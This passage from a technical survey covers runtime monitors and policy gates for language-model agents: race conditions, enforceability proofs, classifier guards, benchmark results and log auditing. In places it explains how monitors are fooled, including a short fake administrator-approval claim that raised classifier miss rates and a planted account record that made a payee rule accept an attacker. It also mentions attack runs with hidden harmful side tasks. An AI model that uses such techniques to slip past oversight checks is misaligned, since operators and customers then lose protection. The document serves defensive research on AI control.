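Timeouts are harder because the gate doesn't know what happened. As Zheng and Long's team point out, a response can time out after the write has gone through. If the gate treats a timed-out refund of T901 as a failure, the agent may refund T901 twice. If it treats the refund as a success, the customer may never get her money. Until the shop has asked the payment service, the safe assumption depends on the policy:

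| Call that timed out | Safe assumption | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of T901 | It went through. | A retry could be a second refund. |
| Transfer of €300 to courier-18 | It went through. | Later transfers could exceed the cap. |
| Payment for W7731 from card-5512 | It did not go through. | The agent could refund a card that never paid. |

*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, applies the same principle to resource budgets. Before a call starts, it reserves the maximum the call could use. If the call definitely never started, it releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum as used.

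### Two refunds at once

Many agents can make several tool calls in parallel. Suppose the agent proposes two refunds of T901 at the same time, and the monitor records each refund only after it succeeds:

| Step | First call | Second call | Recorded refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate finds no refund of T901 and allows the call | | none |
| 2 | Waiting for the payment service | Gate finds no refund of T901 and allows the call | none |
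| 3 | Refund succeeds | Waiting for the payment service | T901 |
| 4 | | Refund succeeds | T901, a second time |

Each check was correct when the gate made it. *Token Budgets* (2026) reproduces the same race with agents that share a spending budget. The program checks the budget before each call to a language model and records the cost afterwards. While one agent waits for its answer, the others pass the check because the program has not yet recorded the cost of the first agent's call.

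The repair is to reserve the value before the tool runs:

1. The gate locks the store of refunds, so that no other check can run.
2. It looks for T901 among the recorded and the reserved refunds. If it finds T901, it releases the lock and refuses the call.
3. Otherwise it adds T901 to the reserved refunds, releases the lock and lets the tool run.
4. If the refund succeeds, the gate turns the reservation into a record. If the refund certainly failed, the gate deletes the reservation. After a timeout, the reservation stays until the shop knows the outcome.

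The lock covers only the check and the reservation, so other refunds don't have to wait for the payment service. In *Token Budgets*, three agents share a budget of 60 units and each tries to reserve 31, so only the first reservation fits.

Reservations can cause refusals that turn out to be unnecessary. If the agent proposes transfers of €300 and €250 to courier-18 in parallel, the gate reserves €300 for the first and refuses the second. If the first transfer then fails, the second could have been allowed, but the agent has to propose it again.

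Running two refund calls one after another prevents a double refund only if the gate waits to check the second call until the first refund is on record. If the gate has already approved both, the second refund still goes through. *Agentao* (2026), another agent runtime, executes calls to the same tool one at a time, but only after they have passed the permission check.

### Which policies a gate can enforce

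Ray proves exactly which policies a gate can enforce if it sees one proposal at a time. The gate has to meet two conditions:

- No violation gets through, whatever the agent proposes.
- The gate never refuses or changes an action in a trace that complies.

Ray calls the first condition soundness, although for monitors soundness means that every verdict is correct. The second condition is called transparency in the enforcement literature.

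A finite trace is viable if at least one continuation complies with the policy, that is, if the trace is not a bad prefix. Ray calls such a trace a "good prefix", although later actions may still violate the policy. The theorem concerns a class of deterministic automata, such as register automata or automata with keyed counters, and policies with which at least one trace complies. A gate from the class can enforce such a policy exactly when the policy is a safety policy and some automaton in the class recognises its viable prefixes.

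A gate can enforce a safety policy by running the policy's automaton and refusing any action after which the trace would no longer be viable. The executed trace then never contains a bad prefix, so it complies with the policy. Every prefix of a compliant trace is viable, so the gate never blocks an action in a compliant trace.

For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety policy:

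1. Some infinite trace *x* violates the policy but has no bad prefix.
2. Let the agent propose the actions of *x* one by one. After each action, the trace so far is still the beginning of some compliant trace.
3. The gate can't tell whether the agent will continue with *x* or with the compliant trace. Transparency therefore requires it to allow the action.
4. The gate allows every action of *x*, so a violation gets through, which contradicts the first condition.

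The policy must therefore be a safety policy. The gate itself then serves as the automaton, because it allows an entire finite trace exactly when that trace is viable.

The preprint's version of step 4 has a gap. It defines a violation as a bad prefix among the executed actions and concludes that *x* must have one, but *x* was chosen because it has none. The proof works if the first condition also requires every infinite executed trace to comply with the policy.

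The theorem means that the memory limits described earlier also apply to enforcement. No deterministic register automaton recognises the set of traces without a repeated refund, so a gate with a fixed number of registers can't enforce single-refund, but one with keyed counters can. Ray shows that even a gate that can be any program can enforce a policy only if it is a safety policy and the program can decide which prefixes are viable.

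Viability depends on all the rules together. In the earlier example, one rule requires a message quoting the card number after every payment, and another bans card numbers from messages. A gate that checks each rule separately allows the first payment, after which the agent can't comply with both. To enforce both rules, a gate has to check them together and refuse that payment.

Letting the gate choose at random or substitute a different action does not extend the range of policies it can enforce. Substitution can make refusals less disruptive, though. For example, if an agent tries to send a refund to the wrong account, the gate could send it to the card used for the purchase instead.

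### Payments that need a confirmation

No gate can enforce the policy that every payment must eventually get a confirmation, because it is not a safety policy. The gate has to allow or block the payment before any confirmation is sent. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation. If it allows the payment, the agent may go on reading orders forever without confirming, and the gate can't reverse the payment.

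Older theories of enforcement differ in what the mechanism may do with an action:

| Mechanism | Response to a forbidden action | Policies it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Execution monitor (Fred Schneider, 2000) | Stops the program | Only safety policies |
| Ray's gate | Refuses the action and lets the agent continue | Safety policies whose viable prefixes it can recognise |
| Edit automaton (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) | Can suppress actions and insert them later | Also some others, including eventual confirmation |

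An edit automaton enforces the confirmation policy by holding back each payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, then releasing both. If the agent never proposes the confirmation, the payment is never made. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the payment, and often it can't. For example, it can't quote a transaction number in the confirmation before the payment service has issued one.

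A ten-minute deadline makes the policy a safety policy, but the gate still can't enforce it, because the violation happens when time runs out and the gate can't stop time from passing. Ray's theorem assumes that the gate can block every event that matters. The shop would do better to have the gate keep a session open while a confirmation is missing, or to build a payment tool that sends the confirmation itself.

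### Guards that rely on a classifier

The shop might also forbid the agent from sending personal data to outside recipients. An equality test cannot recognise personal data in free text, so the gate has to use a classifier. Ray's theorem still applies, but only relative to the classifier's output. If the classifier misses an address, the gate correctly applies the rule to the wrong output and lets the message through.

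Small error rates add up over repeated attempts. If the agent tries to send personal data 20 times and the classifier misses each attempt independently with probability 5%, at least one message gets through with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Lowering the blocking threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless messages. For each miss rate, the information the classifier uses limits how low the rate of false refusals can go.

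Ray tested 23 classifiers, mostly general language models, on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were malicious. Ray set each classifier's threshold using examples of violations, so that the expected miss rate stayed below a target. With a target of 5%, there were too few examples, so every classifier blocked everything. With a target of 10%, a classifier based on Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

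An attacker can also address the classifier directly. Ray added a 16-token claim of prior administrator approval to each malicious instruction, which raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 classifiers by 20 to 60 percentage points. The claim would not affect single-refund or recipient-cap, because their guards compare transaction numbers and amounts.

Applying a threshold to each answer separately also discards information. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent tries to send a summary to an outside service, and the policy forbids this if the summary depends on a message about a certain company. The classifier gives one earlier message a 45% chance of being about the company and another a 25% chance. Both fall below the 50% threshold, so the gate allows the call.

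But the policy depends on whether at least one message is about the company. If the two are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. Without that assumption, it can range from 45% to 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound that holds for any correlation, here 70%, and compare only this bound with the threshold, so their gate would refuse the call. An exact calculation takes too long for large traces, so they use a faster approximation that never underestimates the risk.

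This caution causes unnecessary refusals when the true probability is near the lower end. The method also assumes that attackers can't influence the classifier's error rate, but Ray's 16 tokens influenced it for most of the classifiers tested.

### What the agent does after a refusal

When the model reads that the gate has blocked its call, it may correct the arguments, try another tool or give up. *Agentao* returns an explicit result for each refused call, with an instruction not to attempt the same action by other means. The model may ignore this instruction, so the gate has to check the next call as well.

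Ray measured how gates affected complete runs of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked episodes per condition. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, and the gates used language models of two sizes to score every proposed call.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7B model, high threshold | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3B model, lower threshold | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

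The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. No attack succeeded in the office tasks (560 of the 949 episodes) even without a gate, yet the stricter gate reduced task completion there from 26.4% to 16.3%. The milder gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The agent was a small model that failed most tasks anyway, so these rates may not hold for stronger agents.

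Ray proves that developers can't, in general, predict such results by running the gate over logs from an agent without one. Two agents might behave identically until a gate blocks an action, after which one stops and the other tries a different violation. Their logs without a gate are the same, but the gate has to block more actions to keep the second agent safe.

To look for this effect, Ray repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded, and compared each episode with and without a gate. The stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate. The milder gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour. However, the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments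 on the same episodes, so random variation between runs could account for at least some of the new attacks.

### Several agents, several logs

So far, the gate has read a single trace whose events are in a definite order. Suppose the shop now uses two agents with separate logs. A fraud agent checks orders, and a refund agent may refund an order only if the fraud agent has cleared it and has not flagged it since. The refund agent gets information about these checks only through the fraud agent's messages.

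*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) bases the decision whether to block an action on the causal order of events. One event comes before another in this order if the same agent produced it earlier, if it is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Events that are not connected in any of these ways are concurrent, regardless of their timestamps in the logs.

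A vector clock keeps track of this order. Each agent stores one counter per agent, which gives the number of that agent's events in its own causal past. For every event of its own, it adds one to its own counter. It attaches all its counters to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it first takes the larger of the two values for each counter. In the following run, the clock lists the fraud agent's events first:

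| Agent | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Starts to check W7731 | (1, 0) |
| Fraud | Clears W7731 | (2, 0) |
| Fraud | Sends the result | (3, 0) |
| Refund | Receives the result | (3, 1) |
| Fraud | Flags W7731 after a new report | (4, 0) |
| Fraud | Sends a warning, which has not arrived yet | (5, 0) |
| Refund | Decides on the refund | (3, 2) |

At the last event, the refund agent's clock includes only three of the fraud agent's five events. The flag is not in the last event's causal past.

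Causal Past Logic is a language for guards that use only this past. Adapted from Bollig's example, in which an agent may merge a code change only after it has passed its tests, the shop's guard is:

`@Fraud.order = order AND @Fraud((NOT status = flagged AND NOT status = pending) SINCE status = cleared)`

`@Fraud` refers to the latest fraud agent event that the refund agent knows about. The first half checks that this event concerns the order in question. The second half checks that the fraud agent has cleared the order and has not flagged it or started a new check since then. Without the test for "pending", a clearance for W8802 would carry over to W7731 as soon as the fraud agent began to check W7731.

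To evaluate guards, each agent keeps a table with the truth value of every part of the formula at the latest known event of every agent, along with values such as the order number. Messages carry these tables. The receiver copies an agent's entry only if the message's clock counts more events for that agent than the receiver's own clock, so an old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer information. Bollig proves that the computed truth values always agree with the formula's definition, and a proof assistant has checked the proof. With four agents, evaluating the guard for code changes took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB to each message.

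In the run above, the guard is true and the refund agent sends the money, although the fraud agent has already flagged the order. The monitor has made no error, because the guard concerns what the refund agent could know. For a large refund, the shop might want the refund agent to query the fraud agent again and wait for the answer.

FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, also uses causal order but collects the events of all agents in one graph. An edge leads from each event to the later events that may depend on it. Before a call runs, FORGE waits until the graph contains everything the call may depend on, then evaluates its Datalog rules. In one test system, an agent may query a database of drug labels only after a supervisor has approved the request. The approval must be among the events the query depends on and belong to the same agent session, so an approval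 for an earlier session doesn't count.

FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on every message in its input, which adds edges to the graph that may not reflect real influence. These extra edges can only cause unnecessary refusals under a rule that forbids sending secrets, but under a rule that requires an approval, they could make an unrelated approval count. FORGE's guarantee also requires a complete graph, and the graph may be incomplete if a monitored function starts parallel tasks that send their own messages.

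Causal order does not prevent the double refund either. If two refund agents each propose a refund of T901 at the same moment, neither proposal is in the other's causal past, so a rule that depends only on the causal past allows both. The agents need a shared store in which only one of them can reserve T901.

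## Policy checkers built for language-model agents, and their results

Four research teams have built gates for language-model agents and measured how well they work. Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) and AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez) check tool calls against rules that compare values. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate for skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. Tether (Sistla and colleagues) watches shell commands and tracks where their data goes.

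### The refund-account policy in two languages

An Agent-C rule of the form `before` names a call, a condition on that call, an earlier call, and a condition that links the two. The refund-account policy becomes:

```
before(
  refund(txn=.*, order=w1, to=a1), True,
  payment(order=w2, account=a2), w1 == w2 && a1 == a2
)
```

`True` means the rule applies to every refund, and `.*` matches any transaction. The last line requires an earlier payment with the same order and account.

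AgentLTL uses temporal logic with variables whose values come from the trace. Let refund(*w*, *a*) be short for `CalledWith(refund, {order: w, to: a})`, and payment(*w*, *a*) for the corresponding payment. The policy is then:

∀*w* ∈ orders. ∀*a* ∈ accounts. F refund(*w*, *a*) → (¬refund(*w*, *a*) U payment(*w*, *a*))

F means "at some point" and U means "until". Under this formula, the agent may not refund order *w* to account *a* until *a* has paid for *w*. The checker extracts every order and account from the trace, substitutes each combination into the formula and evaluates each resulting formula separately. With 20 orders and 30 accounts, it performs 600 evaluations, whereas MonPoly needs one lookup in its payment table per refund.

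Li and colleagues give an example with the same structure from a self-driving system. One skill estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. The agent must validate the estimate before the second skill uses it, so the monitor has to check that the estimate in use is the one the agent validated. In a recorded run, the agent never validated the estimate. It checked only the format of the final result, and that check passed.

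### Values the gate has to look up

The same-customer policy is harder to enforce than the refund-account policy because the order's owner appears only in the result of read_order, and by then the agent has already read the record.

Agent-C solves this with state checks, read-only functions that the tools' developers supply, such as one that returns the owner of an order. Before each call, Agent-C runs the state checks that the rules require for that tool and stores the results in the event. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other program changes the data, so the time-of-check flaw described earlier is still possible. AgentLTL lets developers add their own true-or-false functions, which could do the same lookup.

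Agent-C's refund rule also uses a state check for the original payment method. To cover τ-bench's gift-card exception, the rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so it would also accept a card that does not exist or belongs to someone else. The refund tool itself may reject such a card. Kamath and colleagues call the rule a faithful translation of the policy.

### Checking a call with a solver

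Agent-C and VIGIL both pass each proposed call to an SMT solver, but they give it different problems to solve. An SMT solver is a program that tries to determine whether a set of conditions on numbers, text and other values can all be true at once.

Agent-C's solver looks for a continuation of the trace, after the proposed call, that would satisfy every rule. This is the prefix problem applied to all the rules together, so the solver could reject the first payment in the earlier example of conflicting rules about card numbers.

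Agent-C's rules can include multiplication of whole numbers, and no algorithm can determine whether every set of such conditions can be satisfied. Kamath and colleagues limit the solver to two minutes. Agent-C allows a call only if the solver finds a compliant continuation, so it refuses the call if the solver times out, even if the call is harmless.

VIGIL's solver has an easier task because it only checks whether the recorded events and the proposed call already break a rule. Since the trace is finite, VIGIL can replace the variables with values that occurred in it, so the solver doesn't have to handle "for all" statements. Both VIGIL and AgentLTL wait until the run ends to check rules that depend on a later step. AgentLTL evaluates its formulas directly, without a solver.

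If a rule contradicts the events, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the conditions that already contradict one another. Suppose the agent tries to refund W7731 to paypal-9497. The core could contain three conditions:

- The proposed call refunds W7731 to paypal-9497.
- The only payment for W7731 came from card-5512.
- Every refund needs an earlier payment with the same order and account.

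The courier transfer and the message to the customer don't contribute to the contradiction, so the solver can leave them out of the core. VIGIL uses the core to tell the operator which call broke the rule and which earlier events matter.

VIGIL records only tool calls, so it misses whatever happens inside a script that a skill runs.

### Labels instead of values

Tether is designed for this case. It runs each shell command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back network requests. It infers abstract actions, of 11 kinds, from the system calls and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

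Tether remembers labels instead of values. Each file has a label such as Public or Sensitive, and so does the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that uploads a status report to a public website:

| Command | Label of the report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| Copy a sensitive inventory into the report | Sensitive | Allowed |
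| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based on the command's text would have to treat them alike. The label distinguishes them, and it would also stay attached to the inventory data through any number of intermediate files.

Labels catch some leaks that a value comparison misses. If the agent encodes a key file in Base64 and uploads the result, the encoded file inherits the Sensitive label. But once the model itself has read the key, its whole context becomes Sensitive. In the shop session, the harmless message "W7731 cancelled" would then have the same label as a message containing the key, so a rule based on that label would have to block both messages or let the agent send the key.

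Sistla and colleagues contrast labels with monitors that store a history of events, such as one by Brooker and colleagues (2026). They argue that policies for these monitors can follow data only through a fixed number of steps. However, a TOPL automaton, which also works without labels, can follow a chain of any length by overwriting its register.

Tether's policies are programs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues use Lean to prove that a refused action leaves the monitor's state unchanged and that the order of the rules does not affect the verdict. A policy author can also prove properties of a particular policy, for example that it never permits network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. These proofs take the abstract actions as given and do not show that Tether infers them correctly from the system calls. The team tested that inference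 with randomly generated inputs.

### When the facts are uncertain

A label may come from a classifier that makes mistakes. Solko-Breslin and colleagues built a gate that stores upper and lower limits on the probability of each fact. Its Datalog rules use these limits to compute the risk bound described earlier. A developer gets the limits for a fact by testing the component that supplies it on examples with known answers.

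Suppose a tool that removes personal data fails in none of 100 tests. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate is at most about 3%. Over 20 uses, the risk of at least one failure could then be as high as 59%, or 45% if failures are independent. With a threshold of 50%, the cautious gate would therefore refuse the last few actions in a long session, even if the tool had never failed. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods on the agent benchmarks Intercode-NL2Bash and ATBench.

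Kaptein and colleagues propose a framework in which policies also return probabilities. A central engine evaluates the policies for all of a company's agents and keeps the expected violations below a limit. It can use information that no single agent has. For example, a bank's advisory agent may read about a pending deal and then delegate a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they breach the barrier between the advisory and trading departments.

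### Which policies each system can state

In the table, "open" means that the published description does not settle the question.

| System | same-customer | secret-leak | single-refund | refund-account | recipient-cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Yes, with a state check for the owner | Open | Yes | Yes | Only with a state check for the total |
| AgentLTL | Yes, with a custom function for the owner | Yes, with a custom function to search the text | Yes | Yes | Open |
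| VIGIL | After the read; open before it | Open | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Tether | No | Yes, with labels | No | No | No |
| Probabilistic verifier | Yes, if a fact supplies the owner | Yes, if a fact identifies the secret | Yes | Yes | Open |

Kaptein and colleagues' framework accepts any deterministic function as a policy, so it covers all five by definition, but it does not prescribe a language for writing policies.

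Agent-C's entry for secret-leak is open because its documentation is inconsistent about whether a rule that forbids a sequence of calls can refer to the first call's result. The formal definition allows this, but the instructions for rule authors forbid it. The secret-leak policy needs it because the credential appears in the result of read_credential. If the instructions are right, a single-refund rule also can't check whether the first refund succeeded, so it would block a second attempt after a network fault.

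Tether lacks four of the policies because its actions concern files, network addresses and privileges, and have no fields for a customer, an order or an amount.

### After a refusal

When a call fails Agent-C's check, the system backtracks: it deletes the call and has the model generate another from the same point. This requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens (the pieces of text a model generates), which providers of closed models do not share. For those models, Agent-C resends the whole prompt instead. On harmless retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, resending used 600 output tokens per model call and completed 36.5% of tasks, compared with 359 tokens and 42.1% for backtracking. If several attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message that the model reads before its next step.

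In one of these tasks, a customer wants to exchange two kettles. The model first tried to read the order without authenticating him, and Agent-C blocked the call. The model then authenticated him by name and postcode and completed the exchange.

Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to rule violations. "Block-and-warn" refuses a call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. They tested seven models on 12 kinds of task with artificial arithmetic tools, running each model 360 times in each setting.

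They measured compliance with a score:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

| Model | No gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
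| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models, but correct answers rose by only about two percentage points on average. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but their figures show this for only three. They say it did poorly because an agent can't correct its mistakes once the run has ended.

Ending a run can also do damage. If the gate stops the shop's agent after the refund but before it cancels the order, the customer gets both her money and the parcel. In VIGIL, the operator decides whether to undo earlier steps, let the agent make a new plan or involve the user. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as another action that a policy can require. They warn that a company with many agents may produce more approval requests than people can properly review.

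### Agent-C on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, running each task three times. They compared it with DynaGuard, which has a language model judge each call, and AgentSpec, which checks calls against formal rules. "Completed" counts only tasks that the agent finished without breaking a rule.

| Model | Gate | Retail: followed the rules | Retail: completed | Airline: followed the rules | Airline: completed |
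|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
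| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Agent-C's perfect scores for following the rules are expected, because it never executes a call that its rules reject. The scores show that the blocking mechanism works as designed, but not that the rules match the written policy.

The completion figures are more informative, although their definition favours gates because a task does not count as completed if the agent broke a rule. Without a gate, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 62.3% of the retail tasks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tasks that the agent would also have finished without a gate, but by breaking a rule. The metrics also omit the rate of false refusals.

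The two published abstracts report different completion rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The December 2025 version gives 71.8% without a gate and 75.2% with one, but the ICLR conference abstract gives 66.1% and 69.3%. The lower figures match the table above if each task has equal weight. The gain with a gate is about three percentage points in both versions.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 attack tasks for each setting, in which the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five retail tasks and two airline tasks without a gate, and in none with Agent-C. The same team wrote the rules and the attacks, so this doesn't test Agent-C against attacks the rule writers failed to anticipate.

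Agent-C raised the average time per harmless task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480. The average was 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. These times include the model's own work, so they do not show how long it takes to check one call.

### Rules written by a language model

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. With these rules, Qwen3-8B scored 100% for following the rules and 42.1% for completion on the harmless retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules.

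But the generated rule for reading a customer's details requires only that some authentication succeeded. It omits the handwritten rule's check that the customer ID in the call equals the ID that the authentication returned. As written, the generated rule would let a caller authenticate as herself and then obtain a stranger's details.

Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct, but they tested the generated rules only on harmless tasks, in which customers have no reason to ask for someone else's details. A single attack task in which a customer did ask for them would have shown the difference between the versions.

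### Detection by VIGIL and Tether

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled agent runs from two benchmarks, SkillsBench and Skill-Inject. It detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Fewer than 10% of the compliant runs caused an alarm. VIGIL's F1 score, which combines the first two percentages, was 15.8 points higher than that of the best competing system.

Roughly one alarm in ten was therefore false, although the solver should make no errors on a finite trace. The errors probably come from the earlier steps, in which VIGIL turns tool calls into events and the skill's written instructions into formal rules. Some of the labels may also be wrong.

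VIGIL also checked 216 runs of skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. The team confirmed violations in 34 of them. One exposed a defect in how NVIDIA's skills work together, and the maintainer acknowledged the defect. These results are evidence that the method finds real problems, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many violations the other 182 runs contained.

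Tether's tests used recorded coding tasks, some with a hidden harmful side task:

| Benchmark | Attack runs | Harmless runs | Attacks stopped, in scope | Harmless runs refused, in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

All tasks used the same policy, and only the initial file labels changed. The percentages apply only to runs in which Tether can trace every action. They exclude runs that use a database or a background program, and attacks that violate no data-flow rule. Sistla and colleagues do not state in their summary what share of the runs was in scope, so these figures do not give a detection rate for all 344 attacks. If a quarter of the attacks were out of scope and got through, the rate would be 75%.

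Tether can recognise and block any use of a database or background program. Doing so would stop the attacks that depend on them, but also every harmless task that needs them.

### The compliance score as a training reward

Elkoussy and Perez also used AgentLTL's score to train Qwen3-4B on 300 short practice tasks. Half of the reward for each attempt came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference solution.

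| On the full benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| Correct answers | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Average number of tool calls | 50.5 | 9.1 |

The model also improved on types of task it had not practised. But it received all three rewards together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the compliance score contributed.

A weighted score is a limited measure of safety. If the shop gave its five policies equal weight, a session that leaked a credential would still score 0.8. In AgentLTL's benchmark, checks on the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight, so the scores depend little on comparisons of values. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly without a gate but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls.

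A separate experiment tested a rule about values, which required every file name, identifier and number in an answer to appear in an earlier tool result. Three models had to find functions and classes in Python projects. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of its runs, but none of these answers satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models answered from memory. Under a stricter prompt, more answers satisfied the rule, but most of these were refusals, which satisfy it automatically because they contain no identifiers.

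### Comparing the systems

These results don't show how the four systems rank, because each team used different tasks and none compared its system with any of the other three. Agent-C and VIGIL both outperformed AgentSpec, but on different benchmarks. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules for their comparison, so AgentSpec's score there depends partly on the quality of those rules.

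A fair comparison would need people outside the four teams to translate one written policy into each language. Each system could then check the same recorded traces, including pairs that differ in only one value, such as the account in a refund. This test would measure missed violations and false alarms, but it would not measure the effects of refusals, as Ray's proof implies.

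## Auditing agent logs against a policy

The shop can check whether its agent followed the five policies in September by replaying the log through a monitor. A gate can look up missing values in the shop's database, but by October the database may have changed, so an auditor replaying the log can rely only on the values that the recorder stored in September.

### What the log has to contain

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
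|---|---|
| A position number for every event | Refund-account depends on whether the payment came first, and a jump in the numbers reveals a lost event. |
| Time from a trusted clock | Recipient-cap adds up transfers by day. |
| Session and agent | Same-customer gives wrong verdicts if two conversations mix. |
| Normalised arguments and results, each result linked to its call | Every policy compares values. |
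| Approvals, with the exact action each one covers | A rule may require a manager's approval for a refund. |
| Refusals, failures and timeouts | A refund that never happened must not count as the first of two. |
| Versions of the policy and the extractor | If the shop raised its cap on 15 September, a total of €700 may be a violation on the 10th and not on the 20th. |
| The gate's verdict | If the replay finds a violation that the gate allowed, the gate had a different policy or different values. |

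With several agents, one numbering for all events may not exist, and the log then needs the vector clocks that record causal order.

Many systems log only the calls that ran, but *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design that also logs refusals. Agents can only propose changes. A single component accepts or refuses each proposal and adds one entry for the decision to a log from which nobody can delete anything. The entry for a refusal names the rule that the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that the log contains every decision, but not that outside signals, such as a payment service's reply, were recorded correctly.

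The link between a result and its call protects the replay from forged data. Kekatos and colleagues demonstrated this with their rule that flags transfers to payees who are absent from earlier account data. They added one line, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker's account, to the text the agent could read. The rule then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 banking runs it had flagged before. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of 203 runs.

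They then changed the rules to trust a value only if it came from a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted lines no longer had any effect. The new rules performed exactly as well as the old ones on the original runs, so a test without an attacker would not have shown that the old rules were unsafe. The change doesn't help if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

Kekatos and colleagues propose a standard record with twelve fields: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, the state before and after, and a trust domain that shows how far to trust the source. The shop would need to add the amount, the policy version and the gate's verdict.

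### Missing records

A missing record can cause a false alarm or hide a violation, depending on the policy:

| Policy | Loss that causes a false alarm | Loss that hides a violation |
|---|---|---|
| same-customer | c311's authentication, after which the agent read c311's order | The first authentication, because the policy restricts reads only after it |
| secret-leak | The revocation of a key, if the rule exempts revoked keys | The event in which the agent read the key |
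| single-refund | The failure of the first attempt | The first refund |
| refund-account | The payment | The failure of a payment, because a declined card then looks like one that paid |
| recipient-cap | The failure of a transfer | One of the transfers |

Losing the forbidden action itself hides a violation of any of the five.

Adding events to a log can never turn a violation of single-refund, recipient-cap or the basic form of secret-leak into compliance. If the recorded events are correct, an alarm from an incomplete log therefore indicates a real violation, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of compliance. Under refund-account, however, an earlier payment can justify a refund, so a log that is missing the payment can also produce a false alarm.

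### When the verdict is inconclusive

An incomplete log is compatible with several possible traces, one for each way of filling the gaps. The auditor can report a violation if all of these traces violate the policy, and compliance if all of them comply. Otherwise, the right verdict is "inconclusive".

Suppose the position numbers jump from 41 to 45 and the log is otherwise complete:

| What the log contains | Policy | Verdict |
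|---|---|---|
| Successful refunds of T901 at positions 30 and 50 | single-refund | Violation |
| One refund of T901, at position 30 | single-refund | Inconclusive |
| A refund of W7731 to card-9040 at position 50, and no payment from that card | refund-account | Inconclusive |
| The same refund at position 35 | refund-account | Violation |
| Transfers of €450 to courier-18 on the day of the gap | recipient-cap | Inconclusive |
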